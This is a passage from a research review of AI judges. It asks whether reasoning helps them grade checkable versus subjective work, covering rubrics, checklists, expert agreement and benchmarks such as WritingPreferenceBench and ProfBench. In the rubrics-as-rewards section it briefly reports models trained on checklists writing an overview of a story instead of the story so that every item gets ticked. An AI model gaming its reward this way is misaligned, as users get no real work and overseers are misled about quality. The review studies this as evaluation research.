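Most misleadingly, "chat" labels often reflect correctness. Lambert and colleagues give an example of a Chat pair that passed their checks, in which the user asks how many times "Amazon" and two other words appear in a paragraph. The count for "Amazon" is two in the preferred response and one in the other. The correct count is seven, so both are wrong, and the choice between them doesn't depend on taste. The reviewers also discarded a pair of chocolate chip cookie recipes because both contained errors, although people could easily have preferred one of them.

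Lambert and colleagues say that the responses in one group of RewardBench pairs, the 37 hardest from MT-Bench, differed mainly in style. These pairs make up 1.2% of the benchmark and belong to its Chat Hard category, not Chat. Even for these pairs, GPT-4's scores determined which response counted as better.

Unlike the weights, this kind of mixing can distort the gap between categories. Suppose reasoning adds ten points on taste pairs, which make up a fifth of a chat category, and two points on the rest. The category's gain would be 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 points, and a reader would wrongly conclude that reasoning helps little with taste. A reader can also make the opposite error by mistaking the large gain on Chat Hard's instruction-following pairs for a gain in taste.

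### Pairs that differ in quality but not correctness

Testing the benchmark-composition explanation requires a large set of subjective pairs, such as PPE's human votes. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning barely improved a 70B judge's score on those votes. A shortage of items can't explain that result, although noisy votes might.

WritingPreferenceBench, from *Beyond Correctness*, has cleaner labels. Twenty models each wrote five responses to requests for stories, poems, speeches, advertisements and other writing. An automatic screen removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear failures to follow the request. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same response and the scores differed by at least one point. This produced 1,200 English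 and 600 Chinese pairs.

The matching isn't perfect. The researchers describe the responses as matched for length, but the preferred English responses average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, though the medians are closer, at about 960 and 790. A judge that favors long answers might therefore beat chance without assessing the writing. Annotators could also give a 1 to a response in the wrong language, and the rejected Chinese responses averaged 1.1, so some may still have been rejected for obvious failures.

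The table compares reward models that only output a score, judges from the RM-R1 project that reason first, and general-purpose models with no special training as judges.

| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Four score-only reward models, average | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| RM-R1 7B, built on an R1-distilled model | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1 14B, built on an R1-distilled model | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1 7B, built on the chat model Qwen2.5 | 81.8% | 73.3% |
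| Fourteen general-purpose models, average | 55.5% | 52.0% |
| Best general-purpose model in each language | 68.7% | 62.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, reward models that reason reach 81.8% accuracy, but only one of them reached that score, and only in English. Across both languages, the three reasoning models averaged about 65%, against 53% for the score-only models. The score-only average isn't a strong baseline, because one of the four score-only models was built for mathematics and two have nearly identical English scores in every genre, which is probably a copying error.

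The paper also describes the general-purpose judges as no better than random. That may be fair on average, but it isn't true of every model. With 1,200 English pairs, chance typically moves a score by about 1.4 points, so the best English score, 68.7%, is far above guessing. OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0% in Chinese, and its gap below 50% is about four times the typical chance variation for the Chinese pairs. Random labelling errors can't explain that, so o3 seems to have had fairly consistent preferences that differed from the annotators'.

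The paper's claim that judges are very unstable between genres is based on much less data. One reward model scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and another scored 81.8%. Almost all the published scores in that category are multiples of one eleventh, so it probably contains 11 pairs, of which the first model would have judged 2 correctly and the second 9. The English scores suggest about 25 poetry pairs, so even this creative writing benchmark includes very little poetry.

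### Whether reasoning or training made the difference

Reasoning alone can't explain the score of 81.8%. The other 7B RM-R1 judge also reasons before its verdict, yet it scored 25 points lower in English. That gap is about twice the average difference between judges that reason and judges that only output a score.

The weaker 7B judge started from an R1-distilled model, while the stronger one started from a chat model and first learned to imitate explanations written for judging. This fits the training-transfer explanation, because reasoning learned specifically for judging seems to have helped where general reasoning did not. The size of the difference is surprising, though, because Chen, Li and colleagues found an advantage of only about four points on RM-Bench's chat items for the 14B judge with the same kind of preparation.

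The study also lacks an important control, the same Qwen2.5 model trained on the same preferences to answer without reasoning. If that model also scored about 80%, the score would be due to the preference training rather than the reasoning. A judge that always picked the longer text would be another useful comparison, given the difference in average length.

Among general-purpose models, the researchers found no advantage for those they classed as reasoning models. But they classed DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro as standard models, although all three reason before they answer, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate models that reason from models that don't.

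### A retest with thinking on and off

LongJudgeBench provides a better comparison. It tested Qwen3-32B with and without thinking on 526 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, showing each pair in both orders. Thinking raised accuracy from 61.6% to 63.9% with an ordinary prompt, and from 60.7% to 63.7% with a rubric in the prompt. If thinking changed a fifth of the verdicts, chance would typically move each gain by about two points, so both gains could be due to chance. With thinking, the judge also gave inconsistent verdicts across the two orders on 21.3% of pairs, up from 16.0% without it.

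This is fairly strong evidence that the composition of benchmarks isn't the whole explanation. The pairs are subjective, the annotators mostly agreed on them, and the judge got almost 40% of them wrong when it didn't think first, so a gain as large as thinking often brings in maths would have been obvious. For this model at least, a shortage of suitable items could be hiding a gain of no more than a few points.

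Thinking made the same model less accurate on LongJudgeBench's checkable items, which ask whether the final answer to a problem is correct. Its accuracy fell from 49.7% to 45.9% without a reference answer and from 78.8% to 73.4% with one. This reverses the usual pattern, and none of the four explanations predicts it. Part of the drop may be technical, because LongJudgeBench counted a missing verdict as an error, including when the text exceeded the model's length limit, and long reasoning could make missing verdicts more likely.

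Low average scores on the writing pairs can also hide some ability. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.4%, but on 62% of the pairs it chose a different text when the two swapped places, and each of those pairs counts as half right. On the remaining pairs, it must have agreed with the annotators about 72% of the time. Reasoning could therefore raise a judge's score by making it more consistent, without improving its taste.

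Long-form RewardBench, also from 2026, wouldn't help to test this. Most of its labels come from AI judges, according to LongJudgeBench, so it can't show how well a judge agrees with people.

If thinking changes a fifth of the verdicts, researchers need about 1,700 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of three points. The full WritingPreferenceBench has 1,800 pairs, so running several models on all of it, with thinking on and off, would be a reasonable test for a gain of that size.

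## Rubrics and checklists: making subjective evaluation checkable

Thinking may add so little on pairs of stories or poems because the judge has nothing definite to check. A rubric is meant to give the judge something to check by replacing one broad question, such as which poem is better, with several narrower ones that can be answered separately. If they are all yes-or-no questions, the rubric is a checklist.

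### How a rubric judge works

First, experts or a model write the criteria. When a model writes them, *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) gives it only the user's request. The model identifies the type of task and any stated constraints, then sketches what a strong answer would cover and how answers are likely to fail. Finally, it writes four to seven questions about the response that a judge can check separately.

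The judge then scores the response on each criterion, and a program combines the scores. If criterion k has weight wₖ, and cₖ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the total is

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Suppose a user asks for a four-line poem about a harbour in winter, and a model writes this:

> The ferries stopped on Monday. Ice
> has closed the slip where Father moored.
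> I'm Anna. I still coil his line
> and leave the kettle on aboard.

| Criterion | Weight | Can a judge settle it from the text? |
|---|---|---|
| The poem has four lines | 1 | Yes, by counting |
| It names the speaker by line three | 2 | Yes: "I'm Anna" |
| Its details belong to a harbour in winter | 3 | Mostly, though the kettle is debatable |
| The ending moves the reader | 4 | No, this depends on the reader |

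If the judge finds that the poem meets the first three criteria, the poem scores 1.0 when the ending moves the judge and 0.6 when it doesn't. A dull poem about ferries with a named speaker would also get at least 0.6. The rubric makes most of the score checkable, but the criterion that separates a good poem from a dull one is as subjective as before.

Scoring each criterion separately takes more computation, but it makes judges more accurate. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on criteria from existing instruction-following benchmarks, such as whether a response has the required format. Two judges were 7 to 12 points more accurate when they checked one criterion at a time than when they checked the whole list at once. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied long records of AI agents writing code. Every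 judge tested was less accurate when it checked four or five criteria in one call, often by ten points or more.

### Does a rubric change the reasoning gain?

If reasoning doesn't help on subjective tasks because the judge has nothing definite to check, then adding a rubric should make reasoning help there as it does on checkable tasks. But if a judge mainly uses reasoning to decide what matters, a rubric should make reasoning redundant, because the rubric's author has already decided that. Distinguishing these explanations requires testing judges with and without reasoning, both with a rubric and without one.

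The test of Qwen3-32B on creative writing pairs, described in the previous section, includes all four. Thinking added only two or three points, with or without a rubric. These results don't fit either prediction well, though a better rubric might have had more effect. The judges in *Multi-Crit* also had a stated criterion to apply, and thinking still didn't help the two large judges on open-ended tasks.

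*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* tested rubrics and thinking separately, but did not report results for the two combined. Each RewardBench subset had its own rubric. Another condition gave the judge a reference answer written by Claude Sonnet 3.5. The table shows how many points each change added to the accuracy of the 4B Qwen3 judge.

| Category | Rubric | Reference answer | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
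| Chat | −1.9 | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| Chat Hard | +8.8 | +10.3 | +18.7 |
| Safety | +11.2 | +5.8 | +3.5 |
| Maths and code | +1.5 | +8.6 | +19.0 |

The rubric had almost no effect in maths and code, including for the two smaller models. This makes sense, because a judge can't work out the correct answer from a criterion such as "the answer is correct". Thinking must therefore do more in these domains than supply criteria. The rubric worked better than thinking only on safety. Chat is the closest to a test of taste, but the judge had too little room to improve there for the result to be very informative.

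Pan and colleagues always gave judges the criterion and varied whether they reasoned before deciding. When judges checked one criterion at a time, writing a rationale first raised balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on criteria the response met and on those it didn't) from 69.0% to 77.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 75.5% to 82.2% for GPT-4.1. So reasoning helped these judges determine whether a response met a criterion, even when the criterion was given to them.

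These gains may overstate the benefit for ordinary use. Pan and colleagues discarded every criterion on which four AI judges initially agreed, which removed many that were easy to check. The labels also came from models, and people agreed with 85% of them in a sample of 160. Two reasoning models chose the labels for the hardest items, so a judge that reasons might match those labels partly by making the same mistakes.

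It is harder to tell whether the gain from reasoning extends to matters of taste. Pan and colleagues found that judges were about as accurate on criteria of style and tone as on criteria of content. GPT-4o, for example, was right on 79% of the style and tone criteria and 72% of the content criteria. So a stylistic requirement can be fairly easy to check once someone has stated it. But all the judges in that comparison reasoned before judging, so it doesn't show how much reasoning contributed to their accuracy on either kind of criterion.

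### When the judge loses its rubric

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) varied both the rubric and the amount of reasoning. Six AI systems (GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort) answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and then marked one another's answers. With the full marking scheme, changing a judge's effort moved its average mark by at most 0.6% of full marks. More effort did make marks more repeatable. When Luna re-marked the same answer, its marks varied about half as much at high effort as at low.

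Lin then removed parts of the marking scheme for 12 of the questions. Lin measured agreement between the judges with an intraclass correlation, the share of variation in marks that comes from differences between answers rather than between judges. The correlation was 0.880 with the full scheme, 0.888 with only the official answer, and 0.628 with neither the criteria nor the official answer.

Reasoning effort also began to matter once the judges no longer had the official answer. Luna's marks differed from the panel's original marks by an average of 0.143 of full marks at low effort and 0.114 at high effort, a gap about twice as large as when the judges had the official answer. The judges could still tell good answers from bad on a maths question, which they could solve themselves, but did much worse on questions they could check only against the official answer.

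This fits the solve-and-compare explanation, because reasoning partly made up for a missing answer, while a missing list of criteria hardly mattered. However, low effort still involves some reasoning. Also, no person marked the answers, so the study measures agreement between judges rather than their accuracy.

Three of the 12 questions were essays, which are the most relevant to subjective tasks. They had no official answer, so a judge without the criteria saw only the question and the essay. The six systems' essays received marks within 0.04 of one another with or without a rubric, even one with 26 levels, so the rubric didn't help the judges find a difference. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart.

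A judge that doesn't reason can sometimes apply a rubric well. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text, with three reasoning language models on the same criteria. Across 27 comparisons, Jev was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in four. All four losses were on criteria with graded scores, such as the quality of an essay or a conversation, and none were on the two datasets with only yes-or-no criteria.

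That pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning helped mainly with definite criteria. But the judges differ in much more than reasoning, so we can't tell from the comparison what caused the pattern. The comparison does suggest that many yes-or-no criteria need little reasoning, which would fit the larger gains Pan and colleagues found after removing the easy criteria.

### Who chooses the criteria

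A rubric can only help if it contains the right criteria, and models seem to be much worse at choosing criteria than at checking them. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of responses, with a checklist of 2 to 10 items for each request, written by people who hadn't seen the responses. Ordinary judges did no better than guessing on these pairs, and the best methods that had a model write its own rubric reached about 58% accuracy. Judges scored 27 points higher with the human checklists than with their own. Extra computation kept improving results with human checklists but helped little with self-written ones.

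Much of the difficulty comes from requirements that the user doesn't state. For example, a walking tour for elderly visitors needs rest breaks and accessible routes, and an explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents should avoid jargon. A judge that overlooks such a requirement can reason carefully about everything else and still choose the wrong response. So reasoning may supply the criteria on open-ended tasks, but poor ones. In that case, a good rubric would help more than further reasoning.

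The 27-point gap probably exaggerates the problem. The researchers made the benchmark hard by looking for pairs in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone, or in which AI judges had made at least two reasoning errors. These choices put judges that rely on their own criteria at a disadvantage. Nearly half of the pairs also come from coding, science and maths, so the gap doesn't measure how well models judge matters of taste.

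*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) compared model-written checklists with ordinary reasoning. Before giving a verdict, the judge either explained its reasoning or answered each item on a checklist. On 885 pairs that mostly test instruction-following, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. Using the checklist only when a judge's repeated verdicts conflicted made a significant difference in 20 of 48 comparisons.

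On a second task, scoring 250 responses from 1 to 5, using checklists selectively made no significant difference in any comparison. The human experts agreed much less on these scores, with correlations of 0.35 on the easier requests and 0.52 on the harder ones. Checklists therefore worked better where people agreed on what the response had to do. This fits the idea that checklists help with definite requirements, but inconsistent human scores could also have hidden a benefit on the second task.

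### Rubrics as training rewards

A rubric score can also serve as a reward in training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats RLVR as the simplest case, where the rubric has one criterion, with a weight of 1, that checks whether the answer matches a known one. Adding criteria extends the method to tasks where no single check is enough. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that used verifiable rewards for questions with fixed answers and rubric rewards for open-ended ones. The mixture did better than either reward alone.

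The quality of a checklist-based reward depends on the quality of the criteria. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares checklists that a model wrote from the instruction alone with checklists written by a model that also saw candidate responses. GPT-4o rated the second kind as more objective and better overall, with items that more often covered a single point. Seeing responses probably helps a model anticipate real failures, but it can also tie the checklist to features of those particular responses, which is why the *RubricBench* annotators weren't allowed to see any.

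In early experiments, models trained to satisfy these checklists sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself. An overview of a story can mention every element the user asked for, so a judge may tick every item even though there is no story. Training makes such gaps more serious because the model gets many chances to find them.

A better judge can't make up for a bad rubric. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), three Claude models of different sizes agreed on at least 97% of 4,806 individual checks. When a model revised the rubric without safeguards, the verdicts got worse in the same way whichever judge applied it.

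People and judges agree fairly well about whether a response meets a definite criterion. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used GPT-OSS-20B as the judge in training and compared its verdicts with those of two of the researchers on 664 criteria. The judge and the researchers agreed on 89.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.76. Peng and colleagues tested 18 judges on 2,458 human-labelled criteria. On research reports, the best judge scored 94.7%, against an average of 94.5% for the human annotators. On coding records, the best judge scored 89.4%, against 90.5% for people.

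The judges' errors were often misreadings of the criterion. Peng and colleagues found that judges sometimes accepted partial evidence as enough and sometimes added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. A rubric therefore doesn't entirely stop a judge from inventing criteria.

These results don't cover taste. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that called for subjective preferences before labelling. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), which trains a model to write a rubric before it answers, tested the method only on instruction-following and left creative writing as an open question. Agreement on individual criteria also doesn't show that people prefer what the trained model writes. Showing that would require readers to compare its writing with that of the same model trained without rubrics.

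### When judges agree with one another but not with people

If judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear, and rewriting it might make the judges more accurate. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judges, three from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI and Google. The judges scored news summaries (SummEval), medical chatbot replies (HealthBench) and conversational replies (USR).

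Han and Kim split the scoring guidelines into 75 criteria and found those on which the judges disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote these contested criteria, using examples on which the judges had disagreed and the reasons they gave, but no human labels. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other criteria in the same way. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among judges. A rank correlation measures agreement with people for SummEval and USR, while macro-F1 measures it for HealthBench, so the figures aren't comparable between rows.

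| Dataset | Agreement among judges: original / contested criteria rewritten / others rewritten | Agreement with people: original / contested criteria rewritten / others rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.577 / 0.646 / 0.572 | 0.501 / 0.494 / 0.516 |
| HealthBench | 0.375 / 0.362 / 0.359 | 0.681 / 0.659 / 0.665 |
| USR | 0.659 / 0.685 / 0.678 | 0.730 / 0.735 / 0.748 |

On SummEval, rewriting the contested criteria produced a clear increase in agreement among the judges, while rewriting other criteria didn't. Yet the judges' scores came no closer to those of the experts who had scored the summaries. The margin of error allows for an improvement of about 0.02 in the correlation with the experts' scores, but not one as large as the increase in agreement among the judges. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the standards Han and Kim had set in advance.

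The likely reason is that a vague criterion can have several sensible readings. "Relevant" details in a news summary could be those most important to the article or those most useful to a reader. If the rewritten criterion specifies the first, all five judges will apply it consistently, but the experts may have had the second in mind. Without human labels, the rewriting model has no information about which reading the experts intended. Three of the judges also belong to the same family as the rewriting model, which may have made them more likely to agree.

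Han and Kim also tried to replace criteria with simple programs, which would have made them checkable in the strictest sense, but Opus found no suitable program for any of the 75 criteria. The available programs only detected faults such as repetition and cut-off endings, so a wider selection might have covered some criteria. Most of a rubric's criteria still depend on a judge's reading.

The study's judges agreed less with physicians when they used HealthBench's official grading prompt, which asks for an explanation before the verdict, than when they used the original rubric (0.619 versus 0.681). The prompts differ in other ways, so the explanation may not be the cause. But in a preliminary test, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response failed the criterion of *not* asking follow-up questions, then marked the criterion as met. It seems to have confused finding a question with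 meeting the criterion.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found the same gap between consensus and accuracy in other judges, which agreed with one another more than with people on all seven datasets with graded criteria. On chat responses, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and human labels. More reasoning effort didn't change this. The three language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors on these datasets at the default effort and 97% at high effort. About half would be expected if the errors were independent.

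Some of those "errors" are probably disputed labels, because most came from items the human raters disagreed on. But if reasoning gave a judge a substantially different view of a subjective criterion, the judge should have disagreed more often with a classifier that doesn't reason.

### Does a rubric change the question?

A common objection to rubrics is that they replace a hard question with an easier one. A rubric writer might replace "the ending moves the reader" with a more checkable criterion, such as "the ending shows loss through an action instead of naming a feeling". The ending with Anna's kettle passes this test, but so would one in which she throws out her father's boots, whether or not it moved anyone. Reasoning might well help a judge apply the new criterion, but that wouldn't show that reasoning had helped it judge poetry.

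In *OmniVCBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI models in cell biology, two biologists with PhDs scored the same answers with two rubrics, one designed for research proposals and the other for critiques. Their agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.77 with the proposal rubric and 0.47 with the critique rubric. Both biologists also gave the strongest model a higher average total with the proposal rubric, one by 0.8 points and the other by 1.75. A rubric that people apply consistently would make a gain from reasoning easier to detect, as the human-agreement explanation predicts, but the gain would be in judging what that rubric covers.

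Defenders of rubrics can reply that experts don't choose criteria arbitrarily. An editor who writes that a story should avoid stock phrases is recording something that the editor values and an untrained reader might miss. *RubricBench* gives this reply some support. People wrote its checklists without seeing the responses, and the checklists still led judges to the preferred response much more often, which wouldn't happen if the criteria had little to do with what people wanted. However, a reviewer removed subjective and ambiguous items, so the result mainly supports rubrics for requirements that people can state clearly.

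Experts may also value things they can't put into a criterion. Furuhashi and colleagues found that many checklist items with little relation to people's scores still resembled criteria that people had written themselves. They suggest that the human scores were inconsistent, but it's also possible that people's stated criteria leave out much of what determines their scores.

People asked to score a specific criterion may record their general impression instead. In the chat data used by *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, people's scores for correctness and overall helpfulness correlated at 0.94. A judge that assessed correctness strictly could therefore disagree with the "correctness" labels while following the rubric better than the raters did.

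A study of creative writing could test the reply more directly. One group of editors would write a rubric, and another would choose between pairs of stories without seeing it. If the rubric scores predicted those choices about as well as another editor's choices did, the rubric would have captured most of what editors agree on. The AI judge would then score the stories with the rubric and choose the better story in each pair, both with and without reasoning. Comparing the results would show whether any improvement in rubric scoring also appears in the overall choices.

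## Tasks that are only partly checkable

In most of the evidence so far, checkable and subjective judgements come from different tasks. A pair of maths solutions differs from a pair of poems in topic, length and difficulty as well as checkability, and any of these differences could explain why reasoning helps judges with the maths but not the poems. Partly checkable tasks remove many of these differences because the judge applies checkable and subjective criteria to the same response.

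In the legal opinion about the leaking roof, for example, the deadline for suing is checkable, while the settlement advice and the tone are subjective. If reasoning improves the judge's verdicts on the deadline but not on the settlement advice, the difference can't be due to the topic, the length of the opinion or the choice of judge, because those are the same for both.

### How far experts agree

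*GreekBarBench* (Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues, 2025) uses questions from the Greek bar exams and scores each answer from 1 to 10 on each of three things: its use of the facts, the articles of law it cites and its analysis. In one question, a dermatologist's assistant burns a patient's face with undiluted acid. A full answer holds the assistant liable under Article 914 of the Civil Code and her employer liable under Article 922, and explains why. Two lawyers scored models' answers to 87 questions, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) averaged 0.74 across the three scores. That average doesn't show whether the lawyers agreed more on citations than on analysis, so it can't be used to test the human-agreement explanation.

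Experts agreed less in *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), which uses law exams from the University of Zurich. Three legal experts gave each of 50 answers a single score from 0 to 10. Their weighted kappa was 0.49, and two experts typically differed by about two points. Using a single score may partly explain the lower agreement, since two experts can agree on every part of an answer and still weigh the parts differently.

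HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, has physicians write criteria for each conversation. Each criterion adds points for something a good reply contains or subtracts them for an error, and belongs to one of five groups: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (*JHealthBench-L*, 2026) adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan and had two physicians independently judge whether a reply met each criterion. The physicians agreed 75.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. By the formula given earlier, a perfect judge would match about 86% of one physician's verdicts, and a true gain of 10 percentage points in a judge's accuracy would appear as about 7. These estimates pool all five groups, although people probably agree less about communication than about accuracy.

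Experts can also agree almost completely on professional work. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), specialists in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote criteria for long reports and marked each as met or not met. Two others with the same expertise rechecked a sample of 1,127 verdicts, and agreement (kappa) was 0.91. Reviewers had sent back 41% of the criteria for improvement at some stage, which probably removed many vague ones.

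In *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), graders scored spreadsheets that forecast a company's finances, and their scores correlated at 0.99. A finance analyst guided the graders and checked their scorecards, so they weren't fully independent. They disagreed mostly about whether someone else could verify, maintain and rely on the spreadsheet, and rarely about whether the numbers were correct. So even within this task, graders seem to have agreed more on the more checkable parts, which makes it hard to separate the effect of checkability from the effect of agreement.

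### Reasoning judges in law, finance and medicine

Most of these studies can't show how much reasoning helps. Chlapanis and colleagues tested seven judges, none of them a reasoning model, though each had to explain every score before giving it. All seven saw the reference answer. Highlighting its key passages raised GPT-4.1-mini's agreement with the lawyers from 0.72 to 0.86 but lowered agreement for Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model, from 0.82 to 0.75. These figures measure how closely the judge's confidence in ranking one answering model above another matches the lawyers' confidence, not how well they agree on individual answers or on any one of the three scores.

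*PLawBench* reports how well three judges' scores correlated with the experts' on each kind of legal task, but not on each criterion. GPT-5.1's correlation was 0.81 on case analysis but only 0.47 on consultations, while Gemini 3.0 Pro's was 0.81 and 0.86. A judge may therefore be good at scoring one kind of legal task and poor at scoring another, although the benchmark has only 60 consultation questions and the researchers tested the judges on a sample. They didn't compare any judge with and without reasoning.

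Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues varied the rubric instead. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could open the spreadsheets and look up company filings. Its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.20 when it had only a general description of good work, and at 0.63 when it had the rubric the experts had used. That rubric gives an automatic zero for some errors, such as using the wrong fiscal year, so the judge shared the experts' scoring rules as well as their criteria, which may account for some of the improvement. The researchers didn't test a non-reasoning judge.

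*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports that HealthBench's original developers found GPT-4.1, which has no thinking mode, to be the best grader. Its macro-F1 against physicians' verdicts was about 0.71, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) obtained almost the same figure on a sample of 3,000 graded replies. A later version of the benchmark uses GPT-5.4 with low reasoning effort. Neither choice isolates the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in many other ways.

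Fan and colleagues tested both reasoning and non-reasoning judges, but again as different models. They measured how often a judge's score was closer than one expert's to the average of the other two experts' scores. DeepSeek-R1's was closer 70% of the time, compared with 57% for DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model. This suggests a benefit from reasoning, but Qwen3-32B, which they class as a reasoning model, reached 53%, compared with 66% for GPT-4o. Giving every answer 3 out of 10 would reach 51%. Every judge saw a professor's reference answer and gave one overall score, so we can't tell whether DeepSeek-R1 was better at checking citations or at weighing arguments.

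Fan and colleagues also found the largest gaps between judges and people on answers the experts disagreed about. The human-agreement explanation would predict this, but noisy labels produce such gaps whether or not reasoning helps.

### Reasoning gains for separate criteria

Wang, Jung and colleagues come closest to the comparison needed, because they ran the same judges with thinking on and off and published macro-F1 scores for three types of criterion. Extraction criteria cover information the report should contain, reasoning criteria mostly cover its logic and correctness, and style criteria cover formatting and clarity. Each judge saw the report and one criterion at a time, without a reference answer. With thinking off, it answered only "yes" or "no", so the comparison is between a verdict with reasoning and a verdict alone.

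| Judge | Extraction, off → on | Reasoning, off → on | Style, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.2 → 80.1 | 74.5 → 76.7 | 67.7 → 74.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 77.9 → 78.7 | 75.0 → 75.9 | 71.0 → 79.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 77.4 → 78.9 | 73.9 → 75.6 | 65.8 → 72.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.6 → 77.5 | 73.3 → 72.3 | 64.1 → 66.0 |
| GPT-5 (minimal → high effort) | 78.9 → 78.3 | 75.2 → 76.7 | 64.8 → 79.1 |

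Surprisingly, every judge gained most on style. This isn't good evidence that reasoning helps with taste, because the published scores don't separate checkable style criteria from subjective ones. One criterion requires the report to round all share prices and equity values to two decimal places. Anyone can check that by going through the report number by number, but it takes many steps. Another asks for findings to be presented clearly, which is much more subjective.

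Style also makes up only 3% of the criteria, or roughly 110 verdicts in the half of the dataset the researchers used. If thinking changes a fifth of those verdicts, chance would typically move the gain by about four points. GPT-5's gain of 14 points is hard to explain by chance, but gains of six to eight points are less certain.

The gains on the other criteria were probably small because many of those criteria already contain the answer. One "reasoning" criterion asks whether the report states that vaccines are among the most successful and cost-effective health investments. The judge only has to find that statement, not work out whether it is true, much as a judge looks for a given fact in a clinical note. The criterion works like a reference answer, so solve-and-compare would predict little gain from reasoning. Noisy labels can't explain the small gains, because the experts agreed so closely.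 Nor can a lack of room to improve, because the judges had plenty.

The results by subject give some support to the training-transfer explanation. Thinking added about four points to Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on physics reports but one on finance, and nearly five points to DeepSeek-V3.1's score on physics but two and a half on finance. Physics is probably closer than finance to the maths on which models learn to reason. But Claude Sonnet 4's physics score fell from 85.0 to 75.7 with thinking on, which neither explanation predicts.

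Wang, Jung and colleagues used these differences to build a judge from GPT-OSS-120B that reasons at length about physics, chemistry and style, and only briefly about everything else. It scored 78.7, compared with 78.4 for high effort throughout and 77.3 for low effort. They chose where to use high effort after seeing results on the same data, so such a small advantage might not hold on new reports.

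Other 2026 work doesn't fill the gap. The study of mathematical proofs described earlier varied the amount of reasoning but gave each proof one overall grade. The study that included the factual accuracy of long answers compared reasoning models with a classifier, not with the same models without reasoning.

### A crossed experiment

A better test would jointly vary whether the judge reasons, whether it sees a reference answer, and whether the criterion is checkable or subjective. Existing studies have done parts of this. Lin's study of Taiwanese exams varied reasoning effort and removed the official answer, but had no human marks. The long-form benchmark that retested Qwen3-32B varied thinking and the reference, but only for checkable answers.

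In the full experiment, a model with a thinking mode would judge a few hundred legal opinions like the one about the roof. Each opinion would have several checkable and several subjective criteria, and the judge would assess each criterion in a separate call. Five lawyers would label every criterion. The reference would be an opinion on the same case by a lawyer outside the five. Some judges should also receive a reference from an unrelated case, to show whether extra text alone changes the verdicts.

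| Explanation | Gain on checkable criteria | Gain on subjective criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Solve-and-compare | Large without a reference, and mostly gone with one | Little or none |
| Training-transfer | Large where the work resembles maths or code, with or without a reference | Little or none |
| Human-agreement | Rises with agreement among the lawyers | The same as on checkable criteria with equal agreement |
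| Benchmark-composition | As large as in existing benchmarks | Clear, once there are enough items that the judge often gets wrong without reasoning |

The training-transfer prediction is the least certain. If the reference gives the deadline for suing, the judge doesn't have to calculate it, so the task no longer resembles maths. Some criteria should therefore cover the steps of the calculation, which the judge would still have to follow even when given the final date.

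On a subjective criterion, such as whether to settle, a reference shows the judge what one experienced lawyer would advise, though it can't supply a correct answer. If the five lawyers tend to share that view, the reference will raise the judge's accuracy, but we can't learn anything about solving problems from that gain.

### How to read the results

The numbers in this example are invented. There are 250 opinions, each with four checkable and four subjective criteria, which gives 1,000 verdicts of each kind. Each label is the majority view of the five lawyers. The last column is the gain divided by the judge's error rate without reasoning.

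| Criteria | Reference shown | Accuracy, reasoning off → on | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | No | 70% → 82% | 12 points | 40% |
| Checkable | Yes | 90% → 92% | 2 points | 20% |
| Subjective | No | 64% → 67% | 3 points | 8% |
| Subjective | Yes | 68% → 71% | 3 points | 9% |

On checkable criteria, the reference cuts the gain from reasoning from twelve points to two, as solve-and-compare predicts. But the reference also leaves far fewer errors to correct, and the share of them that reasoning removes falls only by half. This suggests that the reference replaces much of what reasoning does, but not all of it.

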